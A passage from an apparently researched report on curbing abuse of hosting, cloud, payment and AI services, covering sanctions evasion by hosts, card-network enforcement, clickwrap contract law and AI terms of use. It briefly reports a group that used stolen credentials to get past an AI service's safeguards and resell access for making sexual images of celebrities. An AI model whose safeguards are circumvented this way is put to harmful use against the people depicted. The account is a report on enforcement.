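Stark appeared around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and its network helped disguise the source of cyberattacks and disinformation. News that the EU planned to sanction Stark leaked almost two weeks before it did so. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Stark's network moved during that time to the.hosting, a new brand under the Dutch company WorkTitans, but Dutch investigators say the move came after the sanctions, according to Security Affairs' *Dutch authorities dismantle hosting network allegedly used for cyberattacks and disinformation*. Researchers identified the same machines under the old and new names by matching their technical fingerprints, as webhosting.today (2026) explains.

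In May 2026 Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men, who face charges of breaking Dutch sanctions law. If the investigators are right, changing the name let Stark's operators keep operating for about another year.

Although Stark was under EU sanctions, it chose a company in the EU as its successor, probably because it already had machines in Dutch data centres and changing the owner on paper was easier than moving them. But this left the servers within reach of the Dutch police. WorkTitans was also vulnerable because a single company, MIRhosting, provided its only connection to the wider internet. McColo had depended on its connections in the same way, though a host that rents from hundreds of suppliers does not.

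Aeza, Zservers and Media Land are Russian, so Western police can't easily reach their owners. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, a front company for Aeza, in November 2025, about four months after Aeza began using it. American officials said Aeza's leaders had tried to hide their connection to the new infrastructure. If owners can set up a new front company in three weeks and authorities take four months to identify it, sanctions will interrupt the business but not end it.

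Some owners have little need to hide. Breached.company's *The Bulletproof Fortress* recounts that Alexander Volosovik, the head of Media Land, had been in the business under various aliases for at least a decade when the journalist Brian Krebs published his identity in 2019. The sanctions came six years later.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies run a "Customer Identification Program" to establish whether each customer was foreign and, if so, verify the customer's identity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run such checks too, which would address the weakness that Alrwais and colleagues had exploited. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers whose transactions might let them train a large AI model capable of supporting cyberattacks.

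The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when KrebsOnSecurity wrote that it was unclear whether the new Trump administration would pursue it. The identity checks are based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, on his last full day in office. The AI reporting requirement came from a later order by President Biden, which Trump revoked when he returned to office, so that part was less likely to be adopted.

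Supporters of identity checks can cite Funnull. Amazon and Microsoft closed its accounts one at a time, and verified identities might have shown them which accounts belonged together. Checks would also make a ban harder to escape, since a real name is harder to replace than an email address. If the checks drove criminals from the big American clouds to smaller hosts, defenders could block those hosts with less harm to legitimate sites.

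The main commercial objection, which KrebsOnSecurity quotes from the law firm Crowell & Moring, is that the checks would put American companies at a disadvantage if other countries didn't impose similar ones. Honest foreign customers might prefer a supplier that doesn't collect their documents. Criminals could also use other suppliers, and by Silent Push's count about 60 per cent of Funnull's addresses already came from companies other than Amazon and Microsoft.

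A more basic difficulty is that Funnull apparently used stolen accounts and people who opened accounts for it. A stolen account has already passed the identity check, and a paid intermediary can pass it with genuine documents. As with verifying domain owners, the result would depend on the quality of the check. A company would have to look for many accounts that share a person or payment method, and for sudden changes in how an old account is used.

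If identity checks added 50 dollars to the cost of each false account, they would be a serious burden for a MaxiDed customer who paid 35 dollars a month for a virtual server. They would hardly matter to an investment scammer, because the average American victim of Funnull's clients lost 150,000 dollars, enough to cover the added cost of 3,000 accounts.

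## Do payment rules work better than takedowns?

An investment scammer can easily replace a lost cloud account. A fraudster who takes card payments also needs an account with an acquirer, which is much harder to replace. A card network can therefore do that fraudster more damage than a host or registrar can, if someone traces the account and the network makes the acquirer close it.

### How a card rule reaches a merchant

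Visa and Mastercard don't contract directly with most of the shops that take their cards, so when a shop breaks a rule, the network penalises the acquirer, the bank that handles the shop's card payments.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) explains how this works for illegal sales. The police, a brand owner or a cardholder can report a shop. Mastercard checks that the shop accepts its cards, identifies the shop's acquirer and gives it five business days to respond, or two if a government body made the report. The acquirer must supply the shop's application and contract, up to a year of sales figures, and evidence linking the offending website to the account the acquirer approved.

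Mastercard can then charge the acquirer $200,000 for each offending merchant. If the acquirer proves that the sales began less than 80 days before the notice, the charge can be $2,500 a day instead. Mastercard may reduce the charge if the acquirer stopped the sales within two business days, or before Mastercard noticed them. These rules give the acquirer a strong reason to close the merchant's account quickly.

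The acquirer often holds some of the merchant's own money to cover such a penalty. Banks consider online pharmacies and similar shops high-risk, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012). A company that processes their payments may charge 10 per cent of sales or more, compared with less than 2 per cent for an ordinary shop. It commonly holds back another 10 per cent for 90 to 180 days in case customers want refunds, so at any time it has the equivalent of 9 to 18 days' sales. The merchant can lose all of this money if someone complains of a crime.

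An acquirer that drops a merchant for fraud must add it to MATCH, Mastercard's database of terminated merchants. Other acquirers must check MATCH before they open an account, and each failure to check can cost them $5,000. They may still accept a merchant that is on the list.

### What a lost account costs

In *Click Trajectories*, their study of 2010 spam, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues compared what sellers would have to replace after different kinds of intervention. The table combines prices from that study and *Priceless*.

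| What the seller loses | Cost of a replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 in bulk, or a few dollars | Minutes |
| Hijacked computers that relay traffic | $5 to $200 per thousand | Available on demand |
| Bulletproof hosting | From $30 a month | Available on demand |
| Card account | Set-up fees, plus the held-back money, sometimes over $1 million | Five days to several weeks |

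Suppose a group of shops sells $1 million worth of pills a month, and its bank holds back 10 per cent of sales for 180 days. After six months, the bank holds $600,000 of the group's money. If the group forfeited that money, it would lose about as much as if registrars suspended 600,000 domains that cost a dollar each. It would also lose card sales while it looked for another bank.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

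Most of the spam in the study advertised shops run by affiliate programs, which supply the website, the goods and the card processing, and pay spammers a commission on each sale. Because each program handles its payments centrally, one test order can reveal the bank behind thousands of websites.

Levchenko and colleagues traced 76 test orders to 13 banks. Three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods, measured by spam volume rather than sales. The figure covers only medicines and herbal products, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. It also assumes that all of a program's sites use the same bank, which the test orders contradicted only twice.

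Domain sales were concentrated too. One Russian company, NauNet, registered almost 40 per cent of the spam-advertised domains. But a seller could move to one of about 900 other registrars, while few banks would knowingly accept such sellers. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study and found only one new bank.

Payment rules can't replace takedowns for every kind of abuse. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and much spam sells nothing. A phishing page, for example, needs no merchant account, so card rules offer little help with the phishing and malware that ICANN's contracts cover.

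Levchenko and colleagues also doubted that anyone could pressure the merchants' banks fast enough, so they suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to those banks. The first large test used a different approach.

### Two years of test orders

In 2010, brand owners, payment companies and the White House agreed on a simpler way to complain about merchant accounts. A brand owner orders its own product from a suspect shop and sends the evidence to the card network. The network uses the payment record to identify the acquirer, the bank that handles the shop's card payments, and tells it to act. In June 2011, Visa raised its fines and restricted which acquirers could take on new online pharmacies.

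McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, followed 40 affiliate programs for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. They attempted 676 orders with Visa cards, and 30 banks processed the 429 that went through. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints by brand owners. Nearly all the accounts named in them disappeared within 30 days. A test purchase costing a few tens of dollars could therefore lead to the closure of an account that had taken weeks to obtain.

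The researchers then looked at the next order from each program that had lost an account. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Lost accounts | Number | Next order used the same bank | Next order used a different bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
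| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| All, no complaint | 185 | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| All, complaint | 48 | 10% | 69% | 21% |

The complaints seem to have achieved little, since orders failed after 21 per cent of the accounts lost to complaints and 18 per cent of the others. But McCoy and colleagues report that card sales of counterfeit software almost collapsed.

The comparison is misleading because the table includes only accounts that had already stopped working. It therefore leaves out the main effect of a complaint, which is to close an account within a month. Accounts without complaints may have closed because too many customers disputed charges or because the bank became worried, so those sellers were probably in difficulty too.

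Combining pharmacies and software sellers also hides a difference between them. Two-thirds of the accounts with complaints belonged to pharmacies, which usually found another bank. For software sellers, the failure rate after a complaint (6 of 16 accounts) was twice the rate without one, but with so few accounts the difference could be due to chance.

The table also covers only one round of complaints, but the software campaign continued, and repeated complaints can destroy a business that would usually survive one. If each lost account had a 38 per cent chance of being a program's last, only about one program in ten would survive five rounds. At the pharmacies' 13 per cent, about half would survive. These figures are illustrative, because real programs would not face the same odds every time.

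What happened to the sellers is better evidence for a collapse. Four banks had handled payments for the affiliate programs selling counterfeit software before a large software company began its campaign in November 2011. Afterwards the programs tried eleven new banks. One program, OEMPay, told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. Someone posted on an underground forum that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", using the trade's name for counterfeit software. One of the four original banks had been caught up in a financial crisis in November 2011, so the campaign didn't cause all of the disruption, but that crisis doesn't explain why the programs also had trouble keeping accounts at other banks.

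McCoy and colleagues credit the software company's persistence. It complained about every program and pursued each new account, so any bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble. Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough. One program, PharmCash, lost two accounts and opened two more at the same banks. When it lost those too, it moved to two banks in China. Still, someone who advertised for pharmacies wrote in March 2012 that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

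The study ended in mid-2012 and did not measure total sales, so it can't show how many customers bought counterfeits elsewhere or whether the software sellers came back.

### How sellers adapted

The complaints depended on test purchases, so sellers tried to screen out test buyers. Fourteen pharmacies phoned customers before charging them, and others demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. Some refused cards from particular banks, so the researchers had to get cards from several issuers. These precautions also drove away real customers. One advertiser said that only about 10 per cent of orders went through after a program began asking for identification.

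By 2016 sellers could pay someone else to screen orders for them. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes companies that processed cards for counterfeit shops, filtered out test purchases and shared lists of suspected investigators. These companies offered sellers the same kind of protection as a bulletproof host.

Sellers also responded by dropping the complainant's products. Two programs that sold software removed the complaining company's titles and were able to keep their banks, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. Pharmacies began to replace Viagra with pills sold under its generic name, sildenafil citrate.

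Transaction laundering hides what a merchant sells by passing its card payments through an account opened for another business. McCoy and colleagues found one software program that charged cards through a Spanish car-rental agency. They also checked the category code that identifies the type of shop to the card network. When their study began in 2010, almost 90 per cent of pharmacy payments had the right code. After Visa named the pharmacy codes in its tougher rules, the share with a wrong code, such as groceries or cosmetics, rose to nearly 70 per cent in the study's last two months. The rules may therefore have made pharmacies harder to find as well as harder to run.

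Laundering is riskier for the seller because it breaks the network's rules whatever is being sold. Anyone can report it, but an outsider has to notice it first. In 2019 a Mastercard vice president bought vape cartridges from Eaze, a Californian cannabis delivery company, and wondered why the site accepted his card. According to BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte*, Mastercard then found that Eaze had been routing payments through fake websites with harmless names.

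Some sellers gave up cards and tried bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin. In 2012 these had little success because customers were used to cards. One large online pharmacy had received over 95 per cent of its revenue through card networks. Cryptocurrency has since become a more practical alternative, at least for investment scams. Victims of these scams often send it directly to the scammer, so closing merchant accounts does not stop those payments.

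### Frauds that kept their accounts

Card networks have also let merchants continue after repeated warnings. A 2022 BuzzFeed News investigation describes iWorks, a group of American companies that sold diet products and guides to government grants. Prosecutors said it billed customers for things they hadn't agreed to buy. Acquirers put iWorks and its related companies on MATCH 29 times, and it was fined about $5 million in one year, but it kept taking card payments. Its founder eventually went to prison for lying to banks.

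Visa's head of compliance testified that Visa itself had not terminated a merchant in at least 16 years, although acquirers did close merchants' accounts, as the iWorks listings show. He said that online merchants would "simply rename themselves" after a ban by Visa, which is also the usual argument against domain takedowns.

MOBE, a company that sold worthless business courses, took in $125 million before the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shut it down in June 2018. One bank had put its owner on MATCH in 2015, and six banks on four continents later warned Mastercard about hundreds of fraudulent transactions. Even a $200,000 penalty, the amount in Mastercard's current rules, would have been less than 0.2 per cent of MOBE's takings.

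Banks typically pass these fines on to the merchant, and a merchant whose fraud is profitable enough can treat them as a business expense. The networks also have less to lose than the banks, since they earn about a tenth of a per cent on each purchase and a bank bears the cost when a victim gets a refund.

Mastercard told BuzzFeed News that it had fined banks and had suspended or ended some of their licences, but it gave no examples. It described MATCH as a tool for banks to use in their own decisions, not a blacklist. Visa said it requires banks to make their merchants comply. BuzzFeed News chose notorious cases and did not count the fraudulent merchants that acquirers removed, so its investigation can't show how often the system fails. But 29 listings on MATCH did not keep a determined merchant out.

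The FTC can sue payment processors when the payment networks do little about misuse. Between 2001 and 2025, it brought 46 lawsuits and one administrative case against companies and people that processed payments. It accused them of ignoring signs of fraud, submitting false merchant applications or laundering transactions. The FTC said one processor, Qualpay, handled nearly $80 million for MOBE despite warning signs. Most of the defendants settled, and courts restricted what processors could do in at least 38 cases. These orders can end a processor's business, but the FTC brings only about two cases a year, so few processors have reason to expect one.

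The same networks thus helped to destroy the counterfeit software trade and left iWorks in business. A likely reason is that the software company had evidence against each account and kept buying and complaining until the accounts closed, while victims of iWorks could only dispute their own charges. Moore and Clayton had found the same pattern in website takedowns, where phishing pages came down quickly because banks pursued them. Publicity can have a similar effect. Both networks dropped the pornography site Pornhub in December 2020, after a *New York Times* article about abuse videos on it. Pressure of this kind can also cause lawful sellers to lose their accounts.

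### Visa's limits on fraud and disputes

Visa's current program doesn't depend on a persistent complainant. Each month it calculates a ratio for online and other remote payments, as Visa (2025) explains:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ completed transactions

Visa classes an acquirer as above standard when its ratio reaches 0.5 per cent, and as "excessive" at 0.7 per cent. A single merchant is excessive at 1.5 per cent in most regions, down from 2.2 per cent before April 2026. According to *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, by the payment company Checkout.com, the charge for each reported fraud or dispute is $4 at acquirers above the standard and $8 in excessive cases.

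A merchant with 100,000 sales and 1,500 cases in a month would reach the limit and could incur $12,000 in charges. That is modest for a large seller, but it recurs every month, and an acquirer with many such merchants could pay far more.

In most regions, the merchant limit also requires at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. A fake shop with 700 customers would escape it even if every sale led to both. A larger seller could stay below the minimum by splitting its sales among several accounts, as long as nobody connected them. The acquirer's ratio would still include these cases, but a few fake shops barely change the ratio of a bank with millions of honest sales.

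*What's possible when the payments ecosystem moves together on security* (Fabara, 2026) reports Visa's first results. Nearly half of the acquirers Visa flagged improved within a quarter, and the ratio among flagged acquirers fell by 45 per cent. Fabara, Visa's chief risk officer, calls this evidence that the program works.

The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Fabara doesn't say how many acquirers Visa flagged or how many merchants those acquirers removed, and more than half of the flagged acquirers did not improve within the quarter. Some improvement would be likely even without the program, because an acquirer flagged after an unusually bad month will often do better the next month. Comparing flagged acquirers with those just below the limit would help separate the program's effect from this expected improvement.

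The ratio can also fall while fraud stays the same. Visa leaves out disputes that merchants settle through "pre-dispute" services, which warn a merchant of a complaint so that it can refund the customer first. Fabara credits part of the improvement to wider use of such tools. They help the customers who get refunds, but a dishonest shop could refund only those who complain, keep everyone else's money, and look better by Visa's measure.

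### Mastercard's 72-hour rule

Mastercard's new rules count those refunds. Since 24 July 2026, an acquirer has had to investigate a merchant within 72 hours of certain warning signs. If it confirms a scam, it must stop the merchant from taking Mastercard payments, as Hyman explains in *How to stop the scammers behind the storefronts* (2026), an article published by Mastercard. Checkout.com lists the signs in *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?*

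| Merchants covered | What starts an investigation |
|---|---|
| Under six months of Mastercard sales and over 500 transactions a month | Refunds and disputed charges together exceed 5% of purchases over 30 days |
| The same new merchants | Two card-issuing banks report that the merchant tricked a customer, or dispute charges with documents that mention a scam |
| All merchants | The share of payments that banks approve falls by half, or below 30%, over 72 hours with more than 25 purchases |
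| All merchants | Mastercard or a monitoring company warns the acquirer of a suspected scam |

Under these rules, the fake shop with 700 customers would attract attention long before it had 1,500 cases. A scammer who returns under a new merchant identity restarts the six-month period, so faces the stricter tests once sales pass 500 a month. This partly answers Visa's old objection that banned merchants rename themselves.

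The acquirer still decides whether the merchant is running a scam. Checkout.com says it will review the website and recent sales, may ask the merchant for documents, and must reach a preliminary decision within the 72 hours. It must record its reasons if it clears the merchant, and add the merchant to MATCH if it closes the account for a scam. Payments Dive, a trade publication, notes that Visa's program leaves such decisions to the companies that process the payments, although it includes incentives and penalties for them.

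The 72-hour investigation starts at the warning sign, not at the first fraudulent sale. If the trainer shop promises delivery in three weeks, few buyers will ask for a refund before then. At 500 dollars a day, the shop makes 10,500 dollars in those three weeks and another 1,500 during the investigation. Even if replacing the merchant account cost 5,000 dollars, the fraud would still be profitable. Holding back part of the sales revenue would help more, because the acquirer would still have that money when the complaints arrived.

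Earlier warnings would also help. Mastercard is introducing a risk indicator that banks can see when a customer tries to pay. According to Hyman, in a trial with one bank it detected about 80 per cent of the merchants the bank had identified as risky, many of them up to 90 days before the bank did. She doesn't report how many honest merchants it flagged, and a bank that declined their sales could ruin a new business.

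The networks' main weakness may now be how easily a merchant can open an account. Many small shops sign up through a payment facilitator, a company that processes cards for many merchants through its own arrangement with an acquirer. Mastercard's *Building digital trust by combating scams and fraudulent merchants* (2025) says that recent large scams have involved facilitators whose merchants each ran hundreds of websites. It recommends limiting each merchant to three web addresses. Mastercard also concedes that so many new businesses open each month that fraudulent ones get past early checks, and that payment companies may lack "the resources, or the incentive" to stop them all.

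The estimate that a card account takes days or weeks to replace is from 2011 and 2012, and it concerned sellers that banks already considered high-risk. A scammer posing as an ordinary shoe shop may be able to replace an account much faster today. If so, closing accounts would deter that scammer less than it deterred the software counterfeiters, even if acquirers always met the 72-hour deadline.

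## Can the terms a customer clicks through be enforced in court?

An acquirer can close a merchant's account, a host can switch off a server and an AI developer can block a user without suing first. A court becomes involved only if the customer sues to get the service back. Winning damages from the customer or an order against further misuse is much harder. The provider must prove that a contract exists, that the customer broke it and that the breach caused a loss, and it needs a defendant who can pay.

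American law leaves companies broadly free to choose their customers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) notes that OpenAI can refuse ChatGPT to anyone, even people who have never agreed to any terms. In a rare exception, hiQ, a data company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won a court order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it. But in 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. Few abusive customers, however, are American companies with a known address, as hiQ was.

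### When a click makes a contract

American courts routinely enforce clickwrap terms, which customers accept by clicking, usually on a box or button marked "I agree". Browsewrap terms are meant to bind anyone who uses the site, but courts usually refuse to enforce them against consumers. Many sign-up pages fall between the two, using what lawyers call a sign-in wrap, where a line near the button says that anyone who continues accepts the linked terms.

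In each of the four leading cases, customers sued a company, and the company replied that its terms required disputes to go to private arbitration. None of the customers was accused of misuse, but a provider that sued a customer for breaking its acceptable use policy would face the same question of whether the customer had agreed to the terms.

*Specht v. Netscape Commc'ns Corp* (2002), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, concerned two free programs. To install Netscape's browser, users had to click "Yes" to its licence. To get a companion program, SmartDownload, they only had to press "Download", and they would see the page's mention of a licence only if they scrolled down. The court held that they had not agreed to SmartDownload's terms.

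The Second Circuit enforced a sign-in wrap in *Meyer v. Uber Technologies* (2017). Uber's payment screen was uncluttered and fit on a phone without scrolling. Directly below the "Register" button, dark print on a white background told users that by creating an account they agreed to the terms, which were linked in blue, underlined text. Meyer said he had never noticed the notice. The court held that a reasonably prudent smartphone user would have seen it, and that choosing not to read the terms made no difference.

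In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that online terms the customer didn't actually know of bind that customer only if the page gives "reasonably conspicuous notice" of them and the customer does something that unambiguously shows agreement. The websites in that case, which offered gift cards and free samples, failed both requirements. The notice was in tiny grey type above a large green "continue" button, its links were the same grey, and nothing indicated that pressing the button meant agreeing to the terms.

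The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025) shows how demanding this test can be. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to gym classes through three screens, each with a link to the terms. The court held, by two votes to one, that she had not accepted them. On the first screen, the notice was below a Facebook sign-up button, where someone signing up by email had no reason to look. The notice on the second said that she agreed "by signing up", but the button read "Continue". The third had the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button marked "Redeem now", but a customer might have thought the button referred to a nearby question about gift cards. The dissenting judge considered all three notices clear and noted that she had clicked three times.

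Uber's screen had a similar mismatch, with a notice that referred to "creating" an account and a button that said "Register". Both courts applied California law, but the mismatch made only ClassPass's terms unenforceable. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, calls the whole system of "wrap" labels "trash", because judges ask about notice and agreement whichever label they choose.

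Later rulings have not settled the matter. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, the Ninth Circuit rejected another sign-in wrap in *Godun v. JustAnswer* in April 2025, although one judge urged the court to revisit its approach. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) contrasts these decisions with a Fourth Circuit ruling that enforced the streaming service CuriosityStream's sign-in wrap.

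A host or registrar can avoid most of this uncertainty by making customers tick a box to accept the terms. It can also bind a persistent offender more easily than ClassPass could bind a gym-goer, because a warning that quotes the policy helps prove that the offender knew the terms. The registrar Register.com won a court order in this way against Verio, a hosting company that was searching Register.com's records of domain owners for sales leads. Verio saw the conditions of use after every search and kept searching, so the Second Circuit held in 2004 that it had accepted them.

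### Fairness rules in Europe

European courts also ask whether the customer agreed, but in consumer cases they look more closely at what the terms contain. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a car dealer who clicked to accept linked terms was bound by a clause choosing the court for disputes, because he could have saved and printed the terms first. Consumers have more protection under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, under which a standard term does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a similar test.

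The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, except on serious grounds, which would normally include fraud. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found potentially unfair clauses in the terms of generative AI services and recommended that consumer authorities investigate, though a court could still find those clauses fair.

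Europe also regulates how providers end service. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give reasons when they suspend a customer for illegal content or a breach of their terms. A European host can still suspend a customer without going to court, but it needs a record of its reasons.

### What a breach is worth

If the trainer shop's host proves that the shop's owner accepted its policy and broke it, contract damages would normally put the host where it would have been if the owner had kept the promise. The host has lost some staff time and perhaps the money from an unpaid bill. The shoppers have lost much more, but the host can't claim their losses as its own. Misuse of infrastructure mostly harms outsiders, so a provider's own loss is a poor measure of how serious the misuse was.

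The provider also has to find the customer, win the case and collect the money:

expected recovery = chance of finding × chance of winning × chance of collecting × damages

In an invented example, a host has lost 5,000 dollars. It has a 50 per cent chance of finding the customer, an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of collecting. Its expected recovery is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 200 dollars, which would barely pay for an hour of a lawyer's time.

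A contract can instead fix the damages in advance. American courts enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. PayPal's user agreement has set damages of $2,500 for each breach of its acceptable use policy, and lets PayPal take the money from the customer's balance. British law is somewhat more generous to the company. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, because the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces and the charge was not out of proportion to it.

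An £85 charge would not deter a fraudster, and if the charge were large enough to do so, a court might reject it as a penalty. Fixed damages are therefore most useful to companies that already hold the customer's money, such as PayPal or an acquirer. A host that is owed $50 would still have to find the customer to collect it.

### Terms that copyright law overrides

Some terms may be unenforceable even when the customer clearly agreed to them, because federal copyright law can override state contract law under a doctrine called preemption. Henderson and Lemley discuss a 2024 case in which X sued Bright Data, a company that copied public posts from X and sold the data. X could not sue for copyright infringement because it does not own its users' posts, so it relied on its terms and on other state laws.

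Judge William Alsup held that copyright law preempted these claims for three reasons. X was trying to exclude others from posts that it only had permission to display. Its terms would have removed the right of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. They would also have restricted material that Congress left free for anyone to use, such as user names and likes. Six months later the court let X proceed with a revised claim that the copying had damaged its computers by causing server failures.

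Courts disagree about when federal copyright law preempts contract terms. The Seventh Circuit held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright, so preemption almost never applies. The Second Circuit took the opposite view in 2022, ruling that copyright law preempted the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Preemption is a much smaller threat to bans on phishing or malware, because they address harm to victims and have little to do with copying.

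Terms also do not bind people who never accepted them. Meta sued Bright Data too, for copying data from Facebook and Instagram, and lost its contract claim in January 2024 because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in. Similarly, a cloud company can cut off a reseller's customers by ending the reseller's service, but it may have no contract on which to sue them.

### Is breaking the terms a computer crime?

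For years, some companies could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, to threaten people who broke their terms. The act covers people who "exceed authorized access" to a computer and allows private lawsuits. Many courts applied it to anyone who used a website in a way its owner had forbidden.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, so using it for a forbidden purpose did not exceed his access. Since then, as Henderson and Lemley explain, breaching a public website's terms has not been enough. The user has to enter a part of the system that is closed to them, for example by getting past a password.

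A phisher who rents a server in the ordinary way therefore commits fraud against the victims but probably doesn't hack the host. Someone who uses a stolen account does hack the host, because they never had permission to enter it. A banned customer who signs up again is a harder case. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the company Power Ventures had broken the act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. So a provider that has sent a clear ban notice may have a claim that its policy alone would not give it.

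### Anonymous and foreign defendants

When customers have used false names, American courts let a company sue them as unnamed "Doe" defendants and then demand records that may identify them. The company can win by default if the defendants never respond, but it may struggle to collect anything from someone in another country.

Google sued two alleged operators of a botnet, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov. SDNY Blog recounts that they ignored the suit at first, then appeared through a lawyer and had the initial default set aside. The court later found that their attempts to obtain evidence from Google were "a willful attempt to defraud the Court", according to King & Spalding's *Southern District of New York Issues Terminating Sanctions*. It also found that Google had good reason to believe that they had offered to hand over the botnet's cryptocurrency keys for $2 million. The court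 entered judgment against the two men and ordered them and their lawyer to pay Google's legal costs.

Court orders are more useful when they apply to companies that the defendants depend on. In a suit over the malware Amadey and StealC, Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order and asked for an injunction directing registries and registrars to transfer or disable the domains involved. Such an order can work without the defendants' cooperation, even if nobody knows who they are.

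Microsoft took a similar approach when a group it calls Storm-2139 misused its AI service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the group collected leaked customer login credentials from public websites and used them to enter the customers' accounts. The group got around the service's safeguards and resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services* reports that Microsoft sued ten people and obtained a temporary restraining order, which it used to seize a website central to the operation.

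The suit also helped Microsoft learn who some of the defendants were. Microsoft's amended complaint identifies "Doe 1" as a person who appears to live in Iran. Microsoft says it learned this through its own investigation and through discovery, the court process for obtaining evidence. The complaint also names three other people, in Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft gained a website and four names from the suit, more than it would have gained by cancelling the stolen credentials. It is less likely to get damages, especially from the defendant in Iran.

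The case is weak evidence that courts will enforce usage policies, because Microsoft did not need to rely on one. The group had used stolen credentials, so Microsoft could sue for computer fraud. It would have had a harder case against a paying customer who made the same images through their own account.

Facebook, now Meta, sued domain sellers instead of phishers over domains that imitated its brands. Unlike most phishers, the sellers OnlineNIC, Namecheap and Freenom could be found and had a business to lose. The suits relied mainly on trademark law and a law against cybersquatting, which is registering names that exploit someone else's brand. Facebook sued the registrar OnlineNIC in 2019, and in 2021 OnlineNIC told the court that it planned to go out of business. Facebook sued Namecheap in 2020, and they settled two years later. Freenom, which had already stopped giving out free domains,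 settled in February 2024 and announced that it would leave the domain business.

### The case against AI terms

AI developers' terms face all of these obstacles and some of their own. Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, write that developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or an injunction to enforce their terms, "likely for good reason".

Their argument begins with what the developers own. An ordinary software company owns the copyright in its program, so it can sue anyone who copies it outside the licence's terms for infringement. But the US Copyright Office has so far refused to protect AI output without a human author. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, may also be too functional for copyright. The code that runs a model probably qualifies, but users can often replace it with other code. An AI developer may therefore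 have little copyright to license.

This leaves contract law, and Henderson and Lemley expect the result to depend on what each clause forbids.

| What the terms forbid | Prospects in court | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a competing model on the outputs | Worst | The clause resembles a copyright the developer doesn't own, and it restricts competition |
| Commercial use of the model | Mixed | Courts often enforce a promise to pay, but this clause can exclude competitors at any price |
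| Infringing other people's copyright | Weak | The clause largely repeats copyright law |
| Specific harms, such as impersonation or malicious code | Best | The clause concerns safety or privacy more than copying |

To test the last category, Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that uses ChatGPT without logging in to write replies for a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could argue that it objects to the purpose of the replies and the damage to its reputation, not to the copying of text. They think this claim might survive because it includes something that copyright does not cover, but they warn that a court that followed Judge Alsup could reject it. Even if the claim survived, OpenAI would have to show that users without accounts had agreed to its terms, find those users and prove what the campaign had cost it.

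Other laws offer little help. Some scholars argue that tricking a model into answering a forbidden question could count as hacking. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, because the user is only asking questions of a system they have permission to use. The Copyright Office has also taken the view that getting around a model's safeguards does not break the law against disabling copyright locks.

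Developers may have reason to avoid a test case. Many trained their models on data copied from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly, website owners could use the ruling against it. Owners have already begun to add "do not train" clauses. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) sets out when such terms bind companies that copy websites and what damages the owners might claim.

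### How far the argument goes

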